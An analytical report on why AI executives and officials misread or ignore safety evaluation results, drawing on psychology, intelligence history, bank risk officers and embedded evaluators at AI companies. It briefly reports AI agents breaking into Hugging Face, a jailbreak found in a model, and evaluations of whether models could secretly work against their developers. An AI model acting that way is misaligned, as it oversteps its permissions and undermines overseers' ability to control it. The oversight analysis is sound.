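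Leigh Tost and colleagues found in 2012 that people who felt powerful discounted experts' advice as heavily as novices'. Encouraging them to see their advisers as partners rather than competitors reduced the problem. These were mostly brief laboratory tasks, whereas a chief executive's power is much greater and lasts for years. That power could make her more dismissive of advice than the volunteers were, or long experience of relying on specialists could make her less so.

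### Too sure to begin with

Someone who is overconfident in her first estimate will revise it too little after a new result, even if she reasons perfectly from there. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found that security officials were far too certain. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilians from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

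Statements that the officials thought were 90% likely turned out to be true only 58% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman used the same scoring as in his earlier experiment on words and numbers, where lower scores are better. The officials averaged 0.280, which is worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. They did know something, because the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence outweighed that benefit.

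A short lesson on overconfidence improved officials' scores. A randomly chosen group first spent an average of two minutes reading that earlier officials had been overconfident. They scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). The gain is useful for so little reading, but the group still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasted.

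Officials also tended to overestimate the likelihood of whatever statement they were considering. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than the Islamic State, and asked others about the reverse. Across 280 such pairs, the average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%. A chief executive who asks "How likely is it that this model is safe?" may therefore get a more reassuring answer than one who asks how likely it is to be dangerous. She could ask one group the first question and another group the second, then check whether their answers add up to 100%.

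The survey measured quick impressions, and careful analysis may do better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. But an executive who hears in a corridor that a model "came in under the threshold" also forms a quick impression.

Beliefs and habits also affect which evidence people look at. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used archives to study how British leaders judged Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s, and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union's. Leaders relied heavily on their own impressions from meeting the other side and on vivid information that fitted their existing views. Intelligence agencies concentrated on military strength, which they had the expertise to track.

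Neither habit is reliably better. Ronald Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped persuade him that Soviet aims were changing, while American intelligence agencies were still focused on Soviet weapons. But Neville Chamberlain met Adolf Hitler in 1938 and wrongly believed he could trust him.

AI executives can form impressions of a model by using it, and they may find these more convincing than a table of scores. But such impressions are a poor guide to rare faults. If a model behaves dangerously in 1 conversation in 100, someone who has 50 conversations with it has about a 60% chance of never seeing the fault (0.99⁵⁰).

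### Data that contradict a view

People sometimes misread simple figures that conflict with their views. In 2019, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues published experiments with 954 Danish local politicians. The politicians saw user satisfaction figures for two providers of a public service and said which had done better. When the researchers labelled one provider public and the other private, politicians made more mistakes if the right answer went against their views on privatisation.

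The politicians' views had a stronger influence when they received more figures, although the researchers had expected more evidence to help them set those views aside. If AI executives behave the same way, a company can't overcome their resistance to an unwelcome result just by adding more tests to the briefing.

Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri found a similar problem among World Bank staff, many of whom work with data. Some staff read figures on whether a skin cream cured a rash. Others read the same figures presented as evidence on whether minimum wage laws reduce poverty. About 65% interpreted the skin cream figures correctly, compared with about 45% for the minimum wage figures. Their political views were related to which mistakes they made.

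Linda Babcock and colleagues tested the effect of a financial stake in 1995. They paid pairs of students to negotiate a settlement in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Of the pairs who knew their sides before reading the case file, 28% failed to agree, compared with 6% of those who found out afterwards. Knowing their side as they read seems to have changed how students interpreted the evidence, not only what they asked for.

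A board could apply this by having directors read an evaluation and write down how serious they think the danger is before they see what a delay would cost. This would probably help directors less than it helped the students, because directors already know that delays are expensive.

### Technical executives and non-technical officials

Some AI executives have both technical training and a large financial stake in their companies. Dario Amodei, for instance, has a doctorate in biophysics and co-founded Anthropic. Executives with this background can ask whether the testers used good enough prompts, which a lawyer on the board might not think to ask. The same knowledge also gives them more ways to find fault with a result they dislike.

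The evidence is mixed on whether expertise makes biased reading worse. In an experiment with American adults, Dan Kahan and colleagues found that people who were better with numbers were more divided along political lines when they interpreted data on gun control. A later replication did not find that skill with numbers widened the divide. The World Bank results show, however, that working with data is not enough to prevent the bias.

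Money could also influence which results an executive decides to check. Suppose a model's true success rate is exactly 50%, and the company considers a score of 20 or more out of 40 tasks alarming. The model has about a 44% chance of scoring below that threshold by luck. If the company repeats the test once whenever the score is alarming, and counts only the latest result, that chance rises to about 68%. This can happen without anyone cheating, because there may be a sensible reason for every repeat. A company could guard against this by deciding in advance when to repeat a test and by counting all the results.

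People with a financial stake in a model don't always see it as safer, because a disaster could ruin the company and an alarming result can also help advertise how capable the model is.

Officials usually have less money at stake and less technical knowledge, so they depend more on someone else to tell them what a result means. They also have political interests. In the study of local government employees, political support for a programme made employees 8.9 points more likely to recommend it than political opposition did.

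The Fable 5 dispute fits this pattern. Anthropic, which had the technical knowledge and much to lose, called Amazon's finding minor. Senior officials, who were not specialists, treated it as serious. But honest reasoning from different information could have produced the same disagreement, and Anthropic may have been right. A side-by-side comparison of what Fable 5 did with the jailbreak and what weaker models did without one would have helped officials more than a phone call. Anthropic's later tests provided the material for such a comparison.

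Nobody appears to have run any of these experiments on AI executives or on the officials who oversee them.

### When it is reasonable to doubt an alarm

Executives may resist a warning for good reason, not only out of bias or ignorance. Suppose 5% of new models are above a danger threshold, and a test flags 80% of those and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 40 correctly and 95 falsely. A flagged model would have only about a 30% chance of being dangerous, so an executive who still thought it was probably safe would be right.

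Friedman similarly suggests that when officials or their advisers feel 90% sure of something, they should treat the chance as closer to 60%. An executive could fairly apply this advice to a tester who has no record of accurate predictions, as long as she also applies it to her own view of the model.

This defence has limits. If a second, independent test also indicated danger, the chance of danger would rise to about 77%, and an executive who hadn't changed her mind would be ignoring evidence. Even 30% is enough to justify the $6 million safeguards in the earlier example. The starting figure of 5% may also be much too low if it comes from last year's models and the new model is several times more capable.

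A strong prior belief also doesn't excuse misreading the figures. The Danish politicians only had to say which provider had the better numbers, and they could have answered correctly without changing their minds about privatisation. An executive can accept that a model scored above the threshold and still doubt that it is dangerous. If her doubt is about the test, she should be just as sceptical when the same test gives a reassuring score. Before the testers run it again, she should also be able to tell them which result would change her mind.

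## How much depends on who delivers the result?

An executive who can't check an evaluation herself has to decide how far to trust the people who bring it to her. She is more likely to listen to people who work closely with her, but they may start to tell her what she wants to hear. Those who keep their distance can be blunter, but she may never ask for their opinion. Intelligence officers have argued about this trade-off for more than 75 years.

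### Kent and his critics

In *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949), Sherman Kent wrote that intelligence officers will study the wrong questions without guidance from policymakers, but may lose their "objectivity and integrity of judgment" if they get too close to them. At the time, he thought too much distance was the greater danger, although people often remember him as a defender of distance. He wanted intelligence officers to talk to policymakers constantly and leave the choice of policy to them.

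Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who reviewed the book that year, thought this was still too detached. He complained that Kent's analysts would predict events as if the United States were only watching them. Kendall wanted analysts to show leaders which parts of a situation they could influence. Wei advises AI evaluators to connect each result to an available policy tool, which is closer to Kendall's view than to Kent's.

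Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis for part of the 1980s, also pushed analysts to serve their readers better. When he was nominated to lead the agency in 1991, former colleagues told the Senate that he had slanted reports on the Soviet Union to suit the Reagan administration. Gates denied it, and the Senate confirmed him. The hearings showed how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a manager who sends drafts back wants more useful analysis or more agreeable analysis.

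### When leaders lean on analysts

Politicisation happens when the people who write or use an assessment bend it to fit a policy that someone already prefers. In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner argues that closeness between analysts and policymakers poorly explains when this happens. Leaders can usually ignore intelligence they dislike, but they have a reason to change it once they have publicly committed to a disputed policy and need to win over its opponents, who could use any disagreement from the government's own experts against them. Leaders may order changes, or only hint at what they want and let ambitious officials work out the rest.

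Rovner's chapter on the Vietnam War compares two assessments made under President Lyndon Johnson. In June 1964, a CIA board chaired by Kent concluded that if South Vietnam and Laos fell to communism, most of their neighbours would probably not quickly follow. This undercut one of the main arguments for fighting, but Johnson had not yet won public support for a large war. His administration ignored the assessment and did not try to change it.

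By 1967, the administration was telling an increasingly sceptical public that it was winning the Vietnam War. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, believed the enemy might have 500,000 people or more, including part-time militia. The American military command in Saigon refused to accept a total above about 300,000. General Creighton Abrams, its deputy commander, warned in a cable that the press would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from a higher figure. The CIA gave way in September. The final estimate put enemy military forces at 223,000 to 248,000 and left out the militia. A few months later, communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive.

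People also disagreed honestly about the numbers, because many of the militia were poorly armed villagers and an officer could reasonably object to counting them as soldiers. But Abrams's cable was about how the figure would look in the newspapers, which had no bearing on the militia's size.

If Rovner is right, an AI company's testers are most likely to come under pressure after the chief executive has announced a launch date or promised investors that a model is safe. Finishing the assessment before making the announcement would probably help with that, whereas moving the testers to another building would not help much.

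### How bad news gets softer

Messengers can soften a message even when nobody pressures them to. In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser reported an experiment in which students learned that another participant should call home because of good or bad news. The students were less likely to pass on what they knew when the news was bad, though they had done nothing to cause it. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for "keeping mum about undesirable messages".

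The students had some reason to be reluctant. Leslie John, Hayley Blunden and Heidi Liu reported 11 experiments in 2019 in which people tended to dislike whoever brought them bad news, even when the messenger clearly had no part in it.

Employees have more to lose than students do. In 1962, William Read compared what managers at three companies saw as their main problems with what their bosses thought those problems were. The more a manager wanted promotion, the less accurate his boss's picture tended to be, though this was less true of managers who trusted their bosses. In a survey published by Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace in 2007, software project managers said they biased about 60% of their status reports. They were about twice as likely to make a project look better than it was as to make it look worse. The managers may not have noticed or admitted all their bias.

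When the physicist Richard Feynman helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights. Managers clearly had not adopted the engineers' figure, but this doesn't show that the engineers' warnings weakened as they were passed up, since managers may have started from a figure of their own.

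Small reductions in a risk estimate at each level of management can together reverse a decision. The testers of the model that completed 12 of 40 tasks put its chance of reaching the danger threshold at 33%. Suppose the result passes through three managers, each of whom thinks the people below are slightly too worried and reduces the figure by a fifth. The chief executive then hears 17% (0.33 × 0.8³). In the earlier example, the $6 million safeguards were worth buying only if the chance was above 20%, so she would not buy them.

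A company can reduce this problem by sending the testers' own words directly to executives rather than through managers. Anthropic's rule that staff comments go to the CEO along with the Risk Report could do this if staff feel safe enough to write what they think. Read's finding about trust suggests that the rule alone won't make them feel safe.

### Risk officers at banks

Banks provide some of the best data on whether the seniority of the person delivering bad news matters. A bank's chief risk officer has to warn colleagues about dangers in business that makes them money. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) studied the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies (firms that own banks) and built an index of how strong and independent their risk management was. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was one of its top executives and was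 well paid compared with the CEO, or if the board's risk committee met often.

Banks that scored well in 2006, just before the financial crisis, had less exposure to risky mortgage securities. In a later version of the study, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) report that banks with strong pre-crisis scores also had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses and better returns during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses and a higher return on assets the next year.

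Cautious boards may both promote their risk officers and avoid risky loans, which could also explain the result. Ellul and Yerramilli partly rule this out by comparing the same banks at different times, so banks that were always cautious can't account for it. But the result could still come from banks that became more cautious and promoted their risk officers at the same time.

Whom the messenger reports to may matter as well as the messenger's rank. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in 2012 that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better returns during the financial crisis than banks where the officer reported to the CEO. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the CEO, which was the weaker arrangement in that study. The bank results are a reason to let the group take its concerns straight to the board's safety committee, though they can't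 show that this would make an AI company safer.

Rank and reporting lines don't guarantee influence. *How do risk managers become influential?* (Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo, 2015) is a study of risk managers at two British banks, called Saxon and Anglo, over several years. The two teams had similar formal influence, but Saxon's became involved in important decisions across the bank while Anglo's remained technical specialists. Saxon's risk managers built tools, such as reports, that business managers could use, and stayed involved to explain what the results meant. Anglo's team was less successful at making its expertise useful to people outside its field.

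AI testers could copy Saxon's team by designing the summary of results with the executives who will read it, then presenting it themselves. But Hall and colleagues studied risk managers' influence and did not examine whether it reduced losses. A risk manager who depends on colleagues liking his reports may also learn which findings they dislike.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

AI companies have recently begun trying to work more closely with outside evaluators while keeping them independent. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may share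 information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company worries about leaking its architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share details when a question is important enough.

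Anthropic can't veto METR's publication of its findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Newer partners have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

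Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas banks can't choose their examiners. Bank examiners can also lose their independence. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not seen the financial crisis coming. His report described a culture of deference to the banks. One employee told him they saw "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job.

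OpenAI's arrangement, announced in mid-November, is narrower. Its four assessors can see internal material such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the responsible researchers, but each gets only what its task requires, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi Mowshowitz set out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

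| Assessor | Task | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers much less than the broad survey METR had proposed |
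| Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Examine the inner workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can also say publicly that OpenAI has refused to confirm something an employee said.

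In September, Sam Altman had promised evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz points out that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the terms a retreat from the promise. They have a reason to be critical, but the limits they object to are in the published terms. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a second assessment in early 2027, with information on how test results affect decisions to release models, which could fill an important gap.

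### What redactions do to trust

The terms came out of a dispute over who would control the reports. Dario Amodei had said in September that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Both companies were worried about trade secrets, which is a real difficulty because some details that readers need to judge a risk would also help a competitor.

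On November 5, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, based on about 11 weeks of work separate from the embedded team's. It concluded that the models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

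Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one. The more evidence a company removes, the more a report's value depends on the reputation of the people who signed it.

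METR works to protect that reputation. It is funded by donations and does not accept payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In August, METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, so it has little need for AI companies' money, but it still needs their permission to see anything that isn't public.

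After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated on OpenAI's premises. Their agreement let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work. In a footnote to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR disclosed that awareness of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected its judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting. METR also changed the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but it stands by the conclusions.

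METR deserves credit for admitting this kind of pressure so openly, which few messengers do. But readers can't tell how the report would have differed if METR had never needed OpenAI's cooperation again. Working closely with OpenAI also clearly improved the investigation. METR's first visit lasted two days, and OpenAI then invited its staff back twice. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the third visit, after pointing out gaps in the earlier data. A harsh report after the first visit might have ended the investigation before those transcripts arrived.

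### CAISI stops publishing

In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the new executive order on AI testing into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models and sharing results inside the government. Some officials believed Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and some resented his growing role because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI argued for keeping CAISI strong. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together and praised Cairncross for protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

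In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre, by then called CAISSI, to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* quotes a White House official as saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to AI decisions. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two former officials who said that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research.

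The administration has a reasonable case for having CAISI's testers work beside the president's advisers. The centre seems to have had no part in the first discussions of Amazon's warning about Fable 5, and testers working beside the advisers would be harder to leave out next time. Supporters of the change also told the Associated Press that it could increase the centre's prominence and perhaps its budget, which is only $10 million a year.

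Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has shown publicly that this has happened. But Rovner thinks politicisation is most likely when a leader has made a public commitment and has critics to answer. The president is in that position, because he has promised American dominance in AI and members of Congress have been asking why the reports stopped.

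Secrecy makes this harder to rule out. The Senate could show how the public paper on Iraq's weapons differed from the classified estimate because it had both documents. As long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders can't check officials' claims about a model against its findings. There are good reasons to withhold some results, since a detailed account of a model's hacking abilities could help attackers, but they don't require withholding everything. The UK AISI still publishes many of its findings, even though one of its officers also advises the prime minister.

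### Andy Jassy's phone call

In the Fable 5 case, the messenger's standing seems to have outweighed the evidence. The government restricted the model a day after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the alarm, although thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak. A junior researcher with the same finding would almost certainly not have reached the Treasury secretary so quickly.

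However, people can pay attention to a result without believing it. In Beynon and colleagues' experiment, a named expert's opinion piece made readers keener to pass on a policy brief but did not significantly change their beliefs. Officials also had a sound reason to take a new finding seriously, because a single successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists, even after thousands of hours of failed attempts.

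A source's reputation probably matters most when the evidence is unclear. In 1994, Shelly Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran gave students a description of a new telephone answering machine, attributed either to *Consumer Reports*, a respected magazine, or to a shop's sales leaflet. Students who thought their opinion hardly mattered judged the machine by the source. Those who thought their opinion mattered relied mainly on the arguments when these were clearly strong or clearly weak. When the arguments were mixed, the source swayed even these students and affected how they interpreted the arguments.

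Officials deciding about Fable 5 were certainly motivated, but experts disputed the importance of the technical finding, so Jassy's position could easily have affected how serious it sounded to them. Nobody can test this without knowing how the same officials would have treated the finding from someone they had never heard of.

It can also be rational to care who the messenger is. The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that a biased adviser can be very informative when he argues against his own bias. Suppose 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous. A cautious tester warns about 18 of those, but also about 40 of the 80 safe ones. A product manager who is keen to launch warns about only 8 of the dangerous models and 3 of the safe ones:

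| | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious tester | 31% (18 of 58) | 5% (2 of 42) |
| Keen product manager | 73% (8 of 11) | 13% (12 of 89) |

An executive should therefore be more alarmed by a warning if it comes from the product manager, and more reassured by silence if it comes from the tester, even if she thinks the tester is better at the job.

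By this reasoning, Amazon's warning about Anthropic deserves extra weight, because Amazon is one of Anthropic's major investors and stood to lose money if the government acted. But Amazon also develops its own AI models, so it could gain from a competitor's trouble. An official who knew about only one of these interests would have misjudged how much to trust the warning.

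## When does a result that is understood and believed lead to action?

A leader can understand a result, trust the person who delivered it and still do nothing. Some of the best evidence on whether leaders act comes from two studies of local government, in which researchers followed up months or years later to find out what mayors and city departments had done.

### Reminder letters in Brazil

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran an experiment at a 2016 convention for Brazilian mayors. They randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 municipalities in their sample and invited the mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those who came also received a printed summary.

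Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending such letters. In the uninvited group, about 32% of municipalities were sending them. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality sent the letters by about 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised that chance by about 4 points on average (10 × 0.38).

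The letters were an easy case because they are cheap and simple, and a Brazilian mayor can order them. The session may also have worked for reasons other than the evidence. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that simply recommending the letters might have had a similar effect.

In a separate experiment, 764 officials, mostly mayors, could use lottery tickets to buy the results of studies on early childhood programmes. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36 for a result. They gave the result a weight of about 0.37 when revising their estimates, though about a quarter did not change them at all. Unlike the participants in Vivalt and Coville's study, they gave good news no more weight than bad.

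The mayors were therefore fairly open to evidence, and some municipalities had probably not been sending letters because nobody had told the mayor that the letters worked. AI executives' own staff run the tests, so telling the executives a result again would probably help less than telling the mayors did.

### What American cities did with their own trials

City officials in the other study already had the results. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies behavioural science to public services. Each trial tested a new version of a letter, email or similar message, such as a request to pay an overdue fine. City staff had helped to design the messages, and switching to the new version cost little. The cities adopted the new version after 27%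 of the trials.

| Type of trial | Share of tested messages that the city adopted |
|---|---|
| The tested message did worse | 25% |
| It did better, but this could be chance | 25% |
| It did better, and the result was statistically significant | 30% |
| The city already sent a similar message | 67% (14 of 21) |
| The city had not sent one before | 12% (6 of 52) |

DellaVigna and colleagues mainly attribute the gap in adoption between existing and new messages to inertia. When a city already sends a letter, someone is responsible for printing and posting it, so adopting the result only means changing a few sentences. A new letter needs staff and has to be added to someone's routine. The gap also appeared between trials in the same city, and for online messages that cost almost nothing to send. Nobody randomly assigned cities to test existing or new messages, so other differences may have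 contributed.

Cities were also more likely to adopt a message if the employee who had worked on the trial still worked there (33%, compared with 19%). City employees told the researchers that it would help if leaders made adoption a priority, and rated stronger evidence among the least helpful options.

At an AI company, the equivalent of rewording a letter might be tightening a filter that already checks users' requests. Pausing a training run is more like starting a new letter, because someone has to reassign staff and computers and explain the delay to customers. This evidence suggests that companies will respond to worrying results by adding safeguards much more often than by pausing training, even when the results are equally strong.

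But an existing routine doesn't guarantee a good decision. The cities adopted a quarter of the messages that had done worse in their own trials, almost the same share as they adopted of the clear successes.

### Warnings of war

Warnings of war involve much higher stakes than tax letters, and the evidence is often ambiguous. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the crucial mistakes in the best-known intelligence failures were made most often by the leaders who received the intelligence, less often by analysts, and seldom by the people who collected the raw information. Leaders tend to interpret ambiguous signs of an attack using the assumptions behind their existing policy, and they have little time to reconsider those assumptions. Betts therefore doubted that reorganising intelligence agencies would prevent many failures.

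*Warning about War* (2019), by Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, challenges the habit of blaming leaders for a lack of political will. The book treats a warning as an attempt to persuade. Whether it succeeds depends on the kind of conflict, the political situation and the relationship between the person giving the warning and the person receiving it.

A warning from Rwanda shows why both explanations are needed. In January 1994, Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers there, cabled UN headquarters in New York that an informant had described hidden weapons and orders to register Tutsi in the capital. The informant suspected that they were being registered so that they could be killed. Dallaire said he would seize the weapons within 36 hours, but his superiors told him not to. The genocide that began in April killed at least half a million people.

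Dallaire's superiors received a specific warning and a proposal for a raid, which they refused. But Dallaire had written that he could not rule out a trap. Three months earlier, 18 American soldiers had died in a battle in Somalia, and UN headquarters feared another disaster. It also thought the raid went beyond the peacekeepers' mandate. A proposal within the mandate might have had a better chance of approval, though it might also have achieved less.

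An AI tester's warning is more useful if it suggests a remedy that the recipient has the authority to carry out. An official who can't order a company to withdraw a model can't act on a recommendation to withdraw it, but she might be able to ask for another test or warn the operators of power stations.

### Studying only the failures

People remember Dallaire's cable because a genocide followed. Collections of ignored warnings therefore contain too few false alarms, and the public record of AI companies' failures is biased in the same way.

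Successful warnings are also hard to identify. In December 1992, the UN Security Council approved sending peacekeepers to Macedonia before any fighting broke out there. While the peacekeepers were deployed, the country stayed out of the wars in the rest of the former Yugoslavia. Leaders may have heeded a warning and prevented a war, but nobody can show that a war would have started without the peacekeepers.

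To learn which warnings lead to action, a researcher would need to compare warnings that leaders acted on with ones they ignored, including false alarms in both groups. For example, finding that most ignored warnings were vague would explain little if most of those acted on were vague too.

### False alarms

Sensible precautions often turn out to be unnecessary. In the earlier example, safeguards cost $6 million, and launching a model above the threshold without them costs $30 million. Suppose four models in a row each have a 25% chance of being above the threshold. Safeguards for all four cost $24 million, while launching all four without them has an expected cost of $30 million. Buying safeguards every time is the better policy, even though on average three of the four purchases will prove unnecessary. By the third unnecessary purchase, the board may have decided that its testers raise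 false alarms.

In spring 1973, Egypt seemed to be preparing for war. Israeli military intelligence thought an attack unlikely, but the army's chief of staff ordered an expensive partial mobilisation anyway, and no attack came. The false alarm made the sceptics look right and precautions look wasteful. In October, intelligence officers again thought war unlikely, and Israel began a full mobilisation only hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. The analysts, who were badly wrong this time, shared responsibility for the failure with the leaders who used their work.

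Statistical evidence also suggests that false alarms do harm. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. A household deciding whether to shelter differs from a board deciding whether to launch, but both have a strong interest in deciding correctly.

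In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht worries about a similar effect in AI. When a company publishes an alarming result, releases the model anyway and nothing bad happens, opponents of regulation gain a reason to dismiss the next alarm. Leicht wants evaluations to lead to an explicit recommendation, ranging from unrestricted release to no release. Evaluators would also say whether a result concerns this model or a trend that could make later models dangerous. Outsiders could then check whether anyone had raised an alarm about that particular model.

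A recommendation should also come with a probability. A tester who recommends safeguards because of a 25% chance of danger has not made a mistake if the model proves safe. But if she does not state the probability, the board cannot tell her apart from a tester who was sure of danger.

### Deciding in advance

Capability thresholds are meant to settle how a company will respond to an evaluation result before anyone knows the result. The company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then chooses a threshold it can measure, such as whether a model completes 20 of 40 dangerous tasks, and states what safeguards it will need if a model reaches that threshold. It should also say how it will check that the safeguards work, and commit to stopping if they don't.

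Deciding in advance how to respond to a high score could help companies for the same reason that already having a letter helped cities. If a company has chosen the safeguards and assigned staff to them, a high score starts an existing procedure. Leaders also have less room to interpret the result to suit a launch, because they agreed on its meaning before they knew which product it would delay.

Many thresholds have committed companies to very little. In 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and it was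 often unclear who had the final say.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since those industries have had decades to develop their practices. They also measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. But a company that had adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so higher scores were possible at the time.

Even a precise threshold needs a margin for error, because a model at the danger level can score below 20 out of 40 by luck. A company could act at 16 instead, but it would then have more false alarms:

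| Model's true success rate | Chance of scoring 20 or more | Chance of scoring 16 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (at the danger level) | 56% | 92% |
| 35% (well below it) | 4% | 31% |

Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how much the safeguards cost and how much harm a dangerous model could do if testing missed it. A company can work this out before testing, when nobody has a particular launch to defend.

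### Moving the line

Companies have changed their commitments as their models became more capable, sometimes just before a commitment would have applied. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to systems that handle the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A month earlier, OpenAI had added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

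In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that such one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", because one company's pause would not make the world safer while the others continued (Tech Trenches, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*). That argument may be sound, but it means the promise lasted only until keeping it looked likely to put Anthropic at a disadvantage, which is when a promise to pause would have mattered.

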